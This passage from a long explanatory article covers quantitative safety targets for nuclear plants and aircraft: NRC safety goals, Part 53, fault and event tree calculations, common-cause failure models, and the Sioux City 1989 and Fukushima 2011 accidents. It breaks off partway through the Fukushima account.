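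A plant that just meets both benchmarks would therefore meet the cancer objective with a margin of a factor of five and the prompt-death objective with a margin of a factor of about 1.7. The benchmarks can substitute for the health objectives only while the conditional probabilities hold. A reactor with much less radioactive material than today's large plants could meet the health objectives with a higher core damage frequency. A reactor with a weak containment might meet the core damage benchmark but miss the prompt-death objective, which is why the NRC uses two measures.

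The NRC considered making the core damage benchmark a fundamental goal, on the same level as the health objectives. Travers (2000), in *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, advised against this on behalf of the NRC's staff, because for most plants the benchmark could be more restrictive than the health objectives and would amount to a new safety standard. Industry representatives made the same argument. A representative of the advocacy group Public Citizen worried instead that the NRC would use revised goals to relax its rules. The staff proposed keeping the numerical benchmark as a subsidiary objective and adding a qualitative goal of preventing severe core damage. In 2001 the commissioners declined to issue any revision, so the 1986 text still stands.

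### What the benchmark implies for whole fleets

The United States has roughly 95 power reactors. If each had a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, the fleet would have one core damage accident every 105 years on average. The world has roughly 440 reactors, and at the same rate they would have one every 23 years on average, with an 83 percent chance of at least one in 40 years. Large early releases, at 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year, would occur about once in 1,050 years in the United States and once in 230 years worldwide.

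The Atomic Industrial Forum anticipated intervals like these. It defended 1 in 10,000 on the ground that it would limit accidents as serious as Three Mile Island to about one every several decades among the reactors it expected. But the interval for the US fleet is hard to reconcile with the 1986 aim of reasonable assurance that no severe core damage accident will occur at a US plant. A plant can meet the benchmark even though the fleet as a whole has a substantial chance of an accident within a working lifetime, whereas the aviation standard refers explicitly to the life of the fleet.

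Designers of newer reactors have aimed for a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, which would lengthen the expected interval between core damage accidents worldwide to about 230 years. In 1990 the NRC's commissioners praised this target but refused to make it a requirement. They expected new designs to be safer than old ones, but the commission has since reaffirmed that the existing goals are sufficient for new plants. The NRC's staff quote that statement in their plans for advanced reactors.

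### Contaminated land and evacuation

The health objectives count only deaths, so an accident that made a town uninhabitable for decades would satisfy them if everyone left in time. Evacuation improves the calculated result because people who leave avoid radiation, and their lost homes are not counted. In 2011, the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan forced more than 100,000 people to leave their homes but caused no prompt deaths from radiation.

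The NRC has known about this gap from the beginning. In 1980 the advisory committee discussed the loss of farmland and water supplies, but said it had no sound basis for a limit. In 1985 the NRC's steering group counted only the economic value of such losses because the rest was hard to quantify. In 1997, after Chernobyl, the staff acknowledged that contaminated land could be a major harm to society. In 2000 they still advised against a numerical goal because their methods for predicting contamination and distant radiation doses were too weak. They suggested a qualitative statement about the environment instead, but it was dropped with the rest of the revision in 2001.

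The Fukushima accident reopened the question of how regulation should treat economic consequences. In 2012 the staff gave the commissioners three options: keep the existing approach, update the guidance on cost-benefit analysis, or explore larger changes such as a separate policy on property damage. Most of the advisory committee favoured exploring larger changes, but three members preferred the update because it would correct inconsistencies and keep the rules stable. The commissioners chose the update in 2013 and added that economic consequences should not have the same regulatory standing as the protection of public health and safety.

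Contamination is hard to predict, but that is a weak reason for having no contamination goal, since the NRC accepts very uncertain estimates of deaths. The core damage benchmark offers some indirect protection, because preventing core damage also prevents contamination, and 1 in 10,000 is about five times stricter than the cancer objective requires. But the benchmark doesn't distinguish a melt inside an intact containment from one that contaminates a region.

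### Why these are goals and not the legal test

The NRC presumes that a plant provides the "adequate protection" required by law if it complies with the regulations, but the agency can demand more if new information reveals an unforeseen hazard. Travers explained that calculated risk is an important measure of safety but leaves out much of what goes into judging adequate protection, such as the quality of construction, maintenance and operation. The NRC's commissioners and advisory committee agreed that how well people run a plant matters greatly, and that nobody could quantify it in the same way.

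In practice, the safety goals mainly affect how much more the NRC can demand of existing plants. Under its backfit rule, the agency must order any change that adequate protection requires. It can order further improvements only if they would substantially increase safety and the benefit would justify the cost. The staff use the goals to judge whether an increase is substantial, and a cut in core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 or more clearly qualifies. A plant whose frequency is already below 1 in 10,000 cannot achieve a cut that large, so the staff have to examine smaller improvements more closely. In 1990 the commissioners wrote that the goals define "how safe is safe enough" and guide how far to go in proposing improvements.

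In 1998 the advisory committee suggested going back to two numbers, an upper limit and a goal. The NRC would act at once above the limit, and would weigh costs against benefits between the limit and the goal. The staff replied that the backfit rule already worked much like this. However, the rule's upper boundary is adequate protection, which has no numerical definition.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation sets targets in pairs, a level and a stricter objective, in its *Safety Assessment Principles*. For the risk that accidents at a site kill an individual outside it, the level is 1 in 10,000 a year and the objective is 1 in a million. Below the objective, inspectors need not press for further reductions, although the operator still has a legal duty to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The British targets also cover the total death toll, which the American objectives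 do not. For accidents that kill 100 people or more, the level is 1 in 100,000 a year and the objective is 1 in 10 million. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisory group recommends a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 a year for existing plants and 1 in 100,000 for new ones. For existing plants, it expects large releases that require a rapid off-site response to be at least ten times rarer than core damage.

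### Limits on changes in risk

When the owner of an American plant asks to change its licence, the NRC considers how much the change would increase the risk. Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions*, describes one acceptable way for the owner to justify the change. The NRC (1997) derived the guide's limits from the safety goals and their subsidiary objectives.

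| Increase in core damage frequency | Increase in large early release frequency | NRC's usual position |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1 million | Less than 1 in 10 million | Will consider it without a full calculation of the plant's total risk, unless there are signs that the total is too high |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | Will consider it if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for large early releases |
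| More than 1 in 100,000 | More than 1 in 1 million | Will not normally accept it |

Suppose a plant has a core damage frequency of 3 in 100,000, and its owner wants to take a backup generator out of service for longer repairs. The NRC will consider the request if the change adds 4 in a million to that frequency, but will normally refuse if it adds 2 in 100,000, even though the total would be 5 in 100,000, or half the benchmark. This calculation is one of five tests. The owner must also show, among other things, that the plant would keep its defence in depth (several independent layers of protection).

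The NRC now wants to use these measures to help decide whether it reviews a plant change before it happens. Existing rules let owners make some changes without asking first, provided they bring no "more than minimal increase" in the likelihood or consequences of accidents. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a proposed rule of July 1, 2026, that would let owners use core damage and large early release frequencies to help show that a change meets this standard. The agency says the calculation would supplement the existing safety case without replacing it. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the commissioners to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Also on July 1, the NRC separately proposed removing "as low as is reasonably achievable" from its radiation protection rules, more than 40 years after it took similar words out of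 the safety goals.

### Part 53 and the choice of risk measure

Part 53, the optional licensing route for new kinds of reactor, took effect on April 29, 2026, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). Applicants must compare the plant's overall risk with a stated objective, but they can propose both the measure of risk and the objective. The NRC must find both acceptable and agree that they provide "an appropriate level of safety", a phrase from the regulation quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *A Perspective on Systematic Risk Evaluations* (2026).

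An earlier draft of the regulation included the quantitative health objectives. The commissioners rejected this in March 2024, and the objectives are now one acceptable option. In its replies to public comments, the NRC (2026) said it left the choice open partly because core damage frequency may mean little for some designs. In certain molten salt reactors, for example, the fuel is already liquid, so "core damage" has no clear definition. The agency also wanted to allow different methods of analysis, and maintained that no single requirement determines whether a plant is safe enough. Applicants must still analyse individual accidents and provide defence in depth.

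Commenters disagreed about how much freedom to allow. One wanted the health objectives in the regulation because they put human health ahead of efficiency. Another wanted to waive them for any reactor whose worst postulated accident would give a dose of less than 1 rem at the site boundary. A third thought it unrealistic to expect a company to invent a risk measure and win approval for it within a single application, given how long the NRC had taken to develop its own. This commenter predicted that most applicants would fall back on the health objectives.

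The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the NRC, objected that the requirement was vague and subjective, which would make it harder for the NRC to ensure that new reactors were as safe as existing ones. The NRC replied that the history of its safety goals was well documented, that applicants could use the health objectives or measures such as core damage frequency, and that further guidance would follow. It concluded that the rule was clear enough to ensure a comparable level of safety.

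That reply shows that applicants have a well-tested option, but the objection concerns those who choose something else. For them, the regulation contains no number that an outsider could use to check the NRC's decision, so comparability depends on how the staff judge each proposal. Using only the health objectives also gives up the indirect protection against land contamination that a stricter limit on core damage provides, although the other requirements of Part 53 may restore some of it.

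The promised guidance could settle part of this dispute. On August 20, 2026, the NRC released a draft of Regulatory Guide 1.263, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), and accepted comments until September 21. The draft describes ways to comply with the rule that NRC staff would accept. Even a final version would not bind applicants, who could still propose other ways to comply.

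## How fault trees and event trees produce a very small probability

Engineers cannot measure such low accident rates before a regulator approves the design, so they work out which combinations of ordinary failures would cause an accident, estimate how often each failure happens, and combine the estimates. Aircraft engineers mostly use fault trees, which trace an unwanted event back to its causes. Reactor analysts use fault trees together with event trees, which trace an initial disturbance forward to its possible outcomes.

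### From functions to failure conditions

Early in the design, engineers list the functions of the aircraft and each of its systems, such as slowing the aircraft on the runway or showing the pilots their altitude. They then consider how each function could be lost or go wrong. The FAA calls this a functional hazard assessment. An altitude display, for example, can go blank or show a wrong altitude without warning. The wrong altitude is usually more dangerous, because pilots who see a blank screen know to look elsewhere. Engineers treat the two as separate failure conditions, which may have different probability limits.

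Engineers then give each failure condition a severity class, which depends partly on whether the crew would notice the failure in time to respond.

No calculation shows that the list of failure conditions is complete. The FAA says that completeness depends on experienced engineering judgement. If engineers overlook a condition at this stage, they never draw a fault tree for it or calculate its probability.

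### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

Hazardous and catastrophic failure conditions usually need a detailed analysis. The engineer writes the failure condition at the top of a page and its immediate causes below it, then the causes of those causes, and so on down to failures whose rates are known. Symbols called gates join each event to its causes. Under an OR gate, any one of the causes is enough. Under an AND gate, all of them have to happen. For two causes A and B, the probabilities are

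OR: P = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

AND: P = P(A) × P(B, given that A has happened)

For an OR gate, engineers often just add the probabilities of the two causes. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a NASA manual (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), notes that this can only overstate the risk, and is accurate when the causes are independent and each has a probability below about 0.1.

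The very small numbers come from AND gates, because the probabilities of independent failures multiply. But if failure B always happens when failure A does, the probability of both is the probability of A.

A single part can appear in several places in the tree. Suppose an aircraft has two hydraulic pumps that run off the same electrical supply. The aircraft loses hydraulic pressure if

(pump 1 fails OR the supply fails) AND (pump 2 fails OR the supply fails)

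Let each pump have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a flight, and the supply a 1 in 100,000 chance. Each bracket then has a probability of about 1.1 in 10,000, and multiplying the two gives roughly 1.2 in 100 million. That answer is wrong, because the brackets are not independent. If the engineer instead multiplies out the logic and discards every combination that contains a smaller sufficient one, what remains is

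the supply fails, OR (pump 1 fails AND pump 2 fails)

These are the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the event. Adding their probabilities gives about 1 in 100,000, roughly 800 times the first answer.

The list of minimal cut sets is useful even without probabilities. If loss of hydraulic pressure would be catastrophic, the engineer can see from the list that the design breaks the ban on catastrophic single failures. A large tree can have so many cut sets that the software drops the least likely ones. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, the result is still generally accurate to at least two significant figures, which is more accurate than the failure data.

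Engineers often find the failures at the bottom of the tree through a failure modes and effects analysis, in which they list the ways each part can fail and trace the effects upwards. The FAA considers an exhaustive analysis of this kind infeasible for modern microcircuits. Engineers may instead list the ways a chip's functions can fail and compensate for the lost detail with pessimistic assumptions, for example that every failure of the chip causes the event they are studying.

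### Failure rates and exposure times

For each failure at the bottom of the tree, engineers need a rate and an exposure time. The exposure time is the time between one confirmation that the part is working and the next. If the crew would notice the failure at once, the exposure time is usually one flight. For a latent failure, it is the interval between checks, which may cover hundreds of flights.

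The FAA recommends taking failure rates from the service history of the same or similar parts in a similar environment, where one exists. The rates should cover all causes of failure, including operational and environmental ones.

Even a good service record leaves a lot of uncertainty about a part's failure rate. If a part has failed five times in 50,000 hours, the best estimate is 1 in 10,000 per hour, but the 90 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.1 in 10,000. A manufacturer with little data on a new part can assume a pessimistic rate and check the part often, then check it less often if it does well in service.

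Some trees also need the probability of an event outside the system, such as a fire or a strong crosswind. If the aircraft must be able to cope with a condition, such as landing in very poor visibility, engineers usually assume the condition is present. The FAA publishes probabilities for some other events, such as 4 in 100 million flights for a cargo compartment fire, and applicants can use these without further justification.

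A few of these published values differ widely. For the probability that a flight gets into a condition requiring a stall warning, the FAA lists 1 in 100 from in-service observation and 4 in a million from a study by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. Choosing one over the other changes the calculated risk for the same aircraft by a factor of up to 2,500.

With these inputs, engineers calculate the probability of the failure condition on a flight of average length. If the condition involves a latent failure, they average over all the flights between checks, because the chance that the part has already failed rises with each flight. They then divide by the flight's length in hours to get the average probability per flight hour.

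### Three channels, one of them a standby

Suppose an aircraft has three channels (separate sets of equipment that can each do the same job), and losing all three would be catastrophic. Two channels are active on every flight. The third is a standby, so a failure in it goes unnoticed until mechanics check it, which they do every 1,000 hours. Each channel, including the idle standby, fails at a rate of 1 in 10,000 per hour. The failures are independent, and each flight lasts one hour.

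The fault tree is a single AND gate with three inputs, so there is one minimal cut set. Each active channel has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during the flight. The chance that the standby has failed is close to zero just after a check and climbs to about 0.1 just before the next one. Its average unavailability, with rate λ and check interval T, is about

λT ÷ 2 = (0.0001 × 1,000) ÷ 2 = 0.05

The probability of losing all three channels is therefore

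0.0001 × 0.0001 × 0.05 = 5 in 10 billion

Dividing by a one-hour flight leaves this unchanged, so the design has half the permitted probability of one in a billion per flight hour.

Suppose the airline wants to check the standby every 4,000 hours. The average unavailability rises to about 0.2, and the result rises to 2 in a billion, twice the limit. (The exact exponential formula gives 1.8 in a billion.) The longest interval that meets the limit is about 2,000 hours. In practice the FAA might still accept 4,000 hours on this criterion, since 2 in a billion is within its usual tolerance.

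The two cases differ only in how long a broken standby can go unnoticed, so the safety analysis also has to set a maintenance schedule. Where necessary, the manufacturer must make a scheduled check a mandatory condition of the aircraft's approval. An automatic test before every flight would cut the probability of losing all three channels to about 1 in a trillion, far lower than with either interval.

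### Latent failures and the 2024 limits

The average of 5 in 10 billion combines two kinds of flight. On about 95 percent of flights, the standby works and the chance of losing all three channels is tiny. On the other 5 percent, the standby has already failed and the crew cannot tell. The chance of losing the two remaining channels on those flights is 1 in 100 million, ten times the limit.

To deal with cases like the Lauda Air crash, the FAA began requiring manufacturers in 2024 to eliminate significant latent failures where practical, and otherwise to minimise how long they can stay hidden. A latent failure is significant if it would lead to a hazardous or catastrophic failure condition when combined with one or more other failures or events.

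A system is exempt if it would meet the ordinary limits even with the latent failure already present. The three-channel system does not qualify, because 1 in 100 million is too high. Mechanics would have to check the standby every 10 hours to meet the FAA's suggested limit of 1 in 1,000 for a latent failure. The FAA prefers a monitor that warns the crew, or an automatic test at power-up. It allows longer intervals where frequent checks would mean complicated work beside the runway, because mechanics might introduce new faults.

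The FAA first proposed making the 1 in 1,000 figure binding for every significant latent failure. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that the figure would apply even where a catastrophe required three, four or five failures at once. The FAA moved the general figure into its guidance and kept a binding version only for catastrophes that result from two failures, either of which could stay hidden for more than one flight.

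For these two-failure cases, the manufacturer first has to show that further protection is impractical. The design must then meet two numerical criteria:

- Once a latent failure has happened, the remaining probability of catastrophe must be "remote", or on the order of 1 in 100,000 per flight hour or less.
- The latent failures that could combine with any one active failure (one that shows itself when it happens) must have a total probability of no more than 1 in 1,000.

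The overall limit of 1 in a billion per flight hour still applies, so a design that only just met both criteria would fail, because its probability would be 1 in 100 million. If the latent failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the remaining failure can happen no more than about once in a million hours.

The FAA's circular includes an example with a 2.5-hour flight and seven minimal cut sets. In the table below, A marks an active failure and L a latent one.

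| Minimal cut set | Probability per flight, in units of 1 in 10 billion | Result under the two criteria |
|---|---|---|
| A1 and L1 | 10 | Fails, because L1 is too likely to be present |
| A2 and L3 | 5 | Fails, because too much risk remains after L3 |
| A4 and L3 | 2.5 | Fails, because too much risk remains after L3 |
| A4 and L5 | 2.5 | Passes |
| A2 and A5 | 1.25 | Criteria do not apply, because neither failure is latent |
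| A2, L1 and L2 | 1 | Criteria do not apply, because it takes three failures |
| A3 and L4 | 0.016 | Passes |

The probabilities add up to about 2.2 in a billion per flight, or 0.9 in a billion per hour. The design therefore meets the overall limit but fails both of the new criteria.

L1 has a rate of 4 in a million per hour and an exposure time of 1,000 hours, so its probability is 4 in 1,000. Checking it every 250 hours would reduce that probability to the permitted 1 in 1,000.

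L3 is harder to fix. After L3 has happened, either A2 (2 in 100,000 per hour) or A4 (1 in 100,000 per hour) would cause the catastrophe, so the remaining risk is 3 in 100,000 per hour. Checking L3 more often does not help, because the criterion applies to the risk that remains once L3 has happened. The designer has to make A2 and A4 less likely, or add a monitor so that L3 cannot stay hidden beyond a single flight.

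In this example, the FAA multiplies each latent failure's rate by the whole interval between checks. This gives the probability that the failure is present just before a check, which is about twice the average over the interval. With the same method, the calculated failure probability for the three-channel system with checks every 1,000 hours would be exactly one in a billion.

### Event trees: from a power cut to core damage

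Fault trees were developed in American aerospace and missile programmes in the early 1960s. NASA lost interest in this kind of calculation after an early estimate of Apollo's chance of success was unacceptably low, and returned to it only after the Challenger accident of 1986. Meanwhile, the nuclear industry adopted it, and the *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) set out the method for the NRC.

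An event tree represents the sequence of a reactor accident, which unfolds over hours as several systems and the operators respond in turn. Analysts list initiating events, such as a broken cooling pipe, and estimate how often each one happens. For each event, they draw a tree that branches according to whether each system needed in response works or fails. They use fault trees to calculate the branch probabilities, then multiply the initiating event's frequency by the probabilities along a path to get the frequency of that accident sequence. The NRC explains that the frequency of an outcome is the sum of the frequencies of all the sequences that lead to it.

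When a reactor loses its outside power supply, it shuts down, but the fuel keeps producing heat, so the pumps that cool it still need electricity. Diesel generators on the site normally provide this. If they fail too, the plant has what the NRC calls a station blackout. Many plants can still cool the core with a pump driven by the reactor's own steam, until the batteries that power the pump's controls run down.

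The following numbers are invented, but they show the steps. Outside power fails once in 25 years, a frequency of 0.04 per year. The plant has two generators. A fault tree for one of them has an OR gate with three inputs: it fails to start (1 percent), it stops while running (3 percent) or it is out of service for maintenance (1 percent). Each generator is therefore unavailable about 5 percent of the time. If the two are independent, both are unavailable with a probability of 0.25 percent, and a blackout has a frequency of

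0.04 × 0.0025 = 1 in 10,000 per year

The steam-driven pump fails in 5 percent of blackouts. If it works, the operators have several hours to restore power, and they fail in 10 percent of cases. If the pump fails, they have about an hour, and they fail in half of cases.

| Steam-driven pump | Power back in time? | Outcome | Frequency per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Yes | Core safe | 85.5 |
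| Works | No | Core damage | 9.5 |
| Fails | Yes | Core safe | 2.5 |
| Fails | No | Core damage | 2.5 |

The chance of restoring power in time depends on whether the pump works, so each branch needs a probability that accounts for what has already happened on that path. The two core damage sequences add up to 12 per million reactor-years, or 12 percent of the NRC's benchmark of 1 per 10,000 reactor-years. The analyst would then repeat the calculation for every other initiating event and add the results.

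The NRC found a similar pattern at Surry, a plant in Virginia. It calculated a mean core damage frequency of 4 in 100,000 per year, with about 68 percent of that coming from blackouts. The result depended mostly on how often outside power failed, how often operators could not restore it, and how reliable the diesel generators were. A later NRC study of American plants estimated lower risks from power loss than earlier studies had, partly because the generators had improved.

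### From core damage to health effects

The calculation up to this point is a Level 1 PRA (probabilistic risk assessment). The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* describes three levels for the plants now operating in the United States, and each level takes its input from the one before:

- Level 1 estimates how often the core is damaged.
- Level 2 starts from those accidents and estimates how often radioactive material escapes, and how much.
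- Level 3 estimates illness, death and contaminated land, taking account of the weather, where people live and how they evacuate.

If the containment in the invented example fails early in 10 percent of core damage accidents and releases a large amount of radioactive material, the large early release frequency is 1.2 in a million per year. If such a release has a 3 percent chance of killing an average person nearby, as in the NRC's 2007 study, that person's risk of prompt death from a power cut at the plant is 3.6 in 100 million per year. The NRC's health objective for all reactor accidents at the plant combined is 5 in 10 million per year.

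A full analysis may have thousands of Level 1 sequences, so analysts group those that leave the plant in a similar condition before starting Level 2. NUREG-1150, the NRC's study of severe accidents at five American plants, uses a fast station blackout at Surry as its worked example of the whole calculation.

The results apply only to the plant as the analysts modelled it. For a more recent Level 3 study of a site with two reactors, the NRC recalculated the risk assuming the site had the backup equipment that the industry proposed in its FLEX strategy and improved seals on the reactor coolant pumps. Both reduced the risk.

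### How uncertainty carries through

Analysts rarely know these inputs exactly, so they give each one a range of possible values and a probability for each value. A computer picks one value for every input, calculates the core damage frequency, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the core damage frequency is.

For Surry, the results had a mean of 4 in 100,000 per year. Five percent were below 0.68 in 100,000 and five percent were above 13 in 100,000. If the results follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the median is about 3 in 100,000, and there is roughly a 9 percent chance that the true frequency is above the NRC's benchmark even though the mean is well below it.

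At Surry the mean and the median are close. They can be much further apart when a sequence depends on several very uncertain inputs. Suppose its frequency is the product of three independent inputs, each of which has a 5 percent chance of being more than ten times its median. On a logarithmic scale, with a bell-shaped curve, each input has a standard deviation σ of 1.4. Multiplying the inputs adds their logarithms, so the variances add up:

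σ² = 3 × 1.4² = 5.9

mean ÷ median = e^(σ²/2) ≈ 19

The mean is 19 times the median, and there is an 89 percent chance that the true frequency is below the mean. A few very high values pull the mean up, because a value a hundred times the median raises the average far more than a value a hundredth of the median lowers it. Reporting both the mean and the median shows the expected harm, most of which the median alone would hide, and how much that harm depends on a few pessimistic possibilities.

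Identical parts cause a further problem when their failure rate is uncertain. In the three-channel example, suppose engineers think the rate is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.8 in 10,000 per hour. The mean is still 1 in 10,000, and because the channels are identical, the same rate applies to all three. The probability of losing all three is 4 in a trillion at the lower rate and 2.9 in a billion at the higher rate. The mean of these two probabilities is about 1.5 in a billion, which is over the limit, although putting the mean rate into the formula gave half the limit. The calculation can therefore understate the risk even when every failure rate is an unbiased estimate and the channels fail independently.

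### When the method works

Fault trees and event trees give useful results when engineers know what parts a system has, how each part can fail, how often it fails, and how the parts combine to produce the accident. A hydraulic system comes close to meeting these conditions. Its drawings show every pump and valve, mechanics have seen most of the ways these parts fail, airlines have recorded how often they fail, and anyone who can read the drawings can trace what happens when a pump stops.

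Even in such a system, engineers can miss an unusual failure. A bottom-up analysis typically covers only the main ways a part fails. The FAA gives the example of an intermittent short circuit in the wiring a monitor relies on, which could stop the monitor from detecting the fault it is meant to catch. Working down from the catastrophe can help, because it directs attention to the places where one obscure failure would defeat the protection.

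Stamatelatos and colleagues suggest several ways to check a finished fault tree. Analysts can confirm on the system diagram that the smallest cut sets would cause the top event, and search failure databases for recorded failures that the tree leaves out. They can also compare the calculated probabilities of partial failures, which happen more often than the top event, with experience. Stamatelatos and colleagues call results of one in a billion or lower "fictitious", and say that an analyst who gets one has generally just missed the more likely causes.

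Aircraft makers use this method to show such small probabilities despite that criticism. The arithmetic in the three-channel example is correct, but an overlooked cause with a probability of 1 in 100 million per flight would make the true risk 21 times the calculated one. The smaller the calculated probability, the rarer an overlooked cause must be to be negligible. The figure is best read as the risk from the failures in the tree, which is one reason the FAA does not accept it as sufficient evidence by itself. It also leaves out failures with a common cause, unless the analyst adds them separately.

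The method can still be used on complex systems. The FAA's example is a system that warns pilots of windshear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction. Its software may be complicated, but the possible failures are false alerts, misleading information and the loss of the ability to predict windshear. Engineers can classify all three without understanding every line of code. To calculate their probabilities, however, engineers also need a rate for each cause. Service records can supply a rate for a broken sensor, but there is no comparable rate for a mistake in the program.

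## When redundant parts fail together

The result of 5 in 10 billion for the three-channel aircraft system came from multiplying three modest probabilities, which assumes that the channels fail independently. A worn-out transistor in one channel does not affect the others, but a flood in a compartment that holds all three will probably disable them all.

A common-cause failure is the loss of several redundant parts through one shared cause. The nuclear industry pioneered the analysis of such failures. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* dates the first guideline on modelling them to an American study of reactor risk published in 1975.

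### The beta factor

The simplest way to add shared causes to a calculation is the beta-factor model. Engineers split each part's failure rate λ in two. A share β of the failures comes from causes that disable every copy at once, and the rest affect one copy at a time. If β is 1 percent and each channel fails at a rate of 1 in 10,000 per hour, the shared causes alone contribute

βλ = 0.01 × 0.0001 = 1 in 1 million per flight hour

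This is about 2,000 times the independent result and 1,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. To meet the limit, β would have to be below about 1 in 200,000.

The usual improvements barely reduce the total risk. Testing the standby before every flight cuts the independent part to about 1 in a trillion, but the total stays at 1 in a million. Adding a fourth identical channel does no better, because the shared cause disables it too.

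Shared causes matter less where independent failures are more likely to coincide. In the invented reactor example, each of two diesel generators was unavailable 5 percent of the time, including 1 percent for maintenance. If 5 percent of their breakdowns have a shared cause, the chance that both are unavailable rises from 0.25 percent to about 0.43 percent. The rate of core damage from power cuts then less than doubles, from 12 to about 21 per million reactor-years. Adding a third identical generator would cut the chance of losing them all by a factor of 20 if failures were independent, but only by about half with shared causes included.

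### Where beta comes from

Nuclear analysts estimate these shares from records of past failures. For the NRC's database, staff at Idaho National Laboratory search the reports that plants file on events and broken equipment, and pick out failures with a shared cause.

Suppose the records for groups of three identical pumps show 195 events in which one pump failed, four in which a shared cause disabled two, and one in which a shared cause disabled all three. That makes 206 pump failures, 11 of them from shared causes, so β is about 5 percent. But the beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause always disables the whole group, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains. The model would therefore count those 11 pump failures as nearly four triple losses, although the records contain only one.

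The alpha-factor model avoids this by giving each size of event its own share, here 97.5, 2 and 0.5 percent. O'Connor and Mosleh's *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment of Common Cause* describes it as one of the most widely adopted models, supported by the NRC's database and software. But the share for triple losses still depends on a single recorded event. The 90 percent confidence interval for the expected number of such events runs from 0.05 to 4.7, so the upper limit is about 90 times the lower.

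More data would help, and Signoret and Leroy (2020), in *Dependent and Common Cause Failures*, stress the need for operators in several countries to share their records. But plants differ, so analysts have to judge whether to count a failure at one plant when assessing another. For example, a fire that disabled two generators in one room is weak evidence about a plant that keeps them in separate buildings.

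They also have to decide which parts belong in a group. The NRC describes a group as parts that have a high potential to fail together and are usually similar in such things as manufacturer, maintenance and environment. It warns that modelling uncertainties could sometimes overstate the risk and affect decisions. It also wants better guidance on causes that affect several reactors at one site.

Although these numbers are weak, analysts cannot leave them out. When the NRC judges how serious a plant's mistake was, it raises the probability of common-cause failure if the same mistake could have affected all the redundant parts. In its experience, this increase often accounts for much of the risk.

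For the aircraft example, no realistic amount of data would be enough. Shared causes could contribute at most 5 failures in 10 billion flight hours. Showing that with 95 percent confidence would take about 6 billion flight hours without a shared failure, twice as many as testing the one-in-a-billion target directly.

### Sioux City, 1989

On July 19, 1989, United Airlines Flight 232, a McDonnell Douglas DC-10 with 296 people aboard, was cruising at 37,000 feet when the front fan disk of its tail engine burst, sending fragments out through the tail. Within moments the gauges for all three hydraulic systems read zero, and the first officer could not control the aircraft.

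Only hydraulic pressure could move the DC-10's flight controls, so the pilots had no manual backup. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990) describes how the designers protected that pressure. Each hydraulic system drew its power from a different engine, and any one system was enough to fly and land the plane. If a pump stopped, motors could pass power from one system to another without mixing their fluid. In an emergency, the crew could also lower a small generator into the airstream to run an electric pump.

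All of these backups needed fluid in the pipes. The designers had run the pipes of system 1 along the left side of the fuselage and those of system 3 along the right, but pipes from all three systems entered the horizontal stabiliser, close to the tail engine. Fragments cut the pipes of systems 1 and 3 there. System 2 lost its fluid when the burst tore away equipment on the engine. The crew lowered the generator, but it did not help because the systems had no fluid left to pump.

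They steered by varying the thrust of the two wing engines, with help from an off-duty instructor who was travelling as a passenger. Forty-four minutes after the burst, the aircraft crashed on a runway at Sioux City, Iowa. The crash killed 111 people, and another passenger died of injuries a month later.

The disk burst because of a flaw in the titanium used to make it in 1971. A crack grew from the flaw and was about half an inch long at the last inspection, 760 flights before the accident, but the inspectors missed it. Better pumps and valves would not have helped, because the hydraulic systems were working until the fragments hit them.

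During certification, the FAA had required features to minimise hazardous damage from a burst rotor. Douglas, the manufacturer, replied in July 1970 that the probability of one engine's failure harming the other engines or systems was "extremely remote". The FAA accepted this answer 16 days later. It did not publish detailed guidance on where fragments might fly until 1988.

The figures quoted after the crash are second-hand, so they are weaker evidence of what Douglas assumed than the 1970 letter. Haynes (1991), the captain of Flight 232, recalled that designers had put the loss of all three systems at one in a billion. Three independent systems that each failed once in 1,000 hours would give that result for a one-hour flight. The Los Angeles Times' *Fear of Flying* quoted an outside expert who said that designers expected such a loss about once in 300 years. That would be once in 2.6 million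 hours for one aircraft in constant use, or once in 360 million hours for a fleet of 400 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year.

Earlier accidents should have cast doubt on that assumption. The NTSB lists three large airliners that had lost several hydraulic systems to one cause. In 1971 a Boeing 747 hit a lighting structure on take-off and lost three of its four systems. In 1981 a Lockheed L-1011 lost three of its four when the fan separated from its tail engine. Both aircraft landed safely with their one remaining system. In 1985 a bulkhead burst in a Japanese 747 and destroyed all four systems, and more than 500 people died.

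After Sioux City, Douglas added a valve that shuts off the tail section of hydraulic system 3 if the system's fluid runs low, which keeps enough fluid for limited control. The NTSB saw no inherent safety advantage in adding more hydraulic systems. It wanted research into backup controls that used a different source of power.

### Fukushima Daiichi, 2011

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Japan's Pacific coast cut the outside power to Fukushima Daiichi, a plant with six reactors. The three that were running shut down automatically, and the emergency diesel generators started. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded the site to roughly 14 or 15 metres above sea level, covering the ground around Units 1 to 4, which was at 10 metres.

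Only one of the twelve generators available that day kept supplying power. Most were in basements that flooded, and most also depended on cooling water from shore pumps that the wave wrecked. Two air-cooled generators stayed dry on a higher floor, but their power was distributed through switchgear in a flooded basement.

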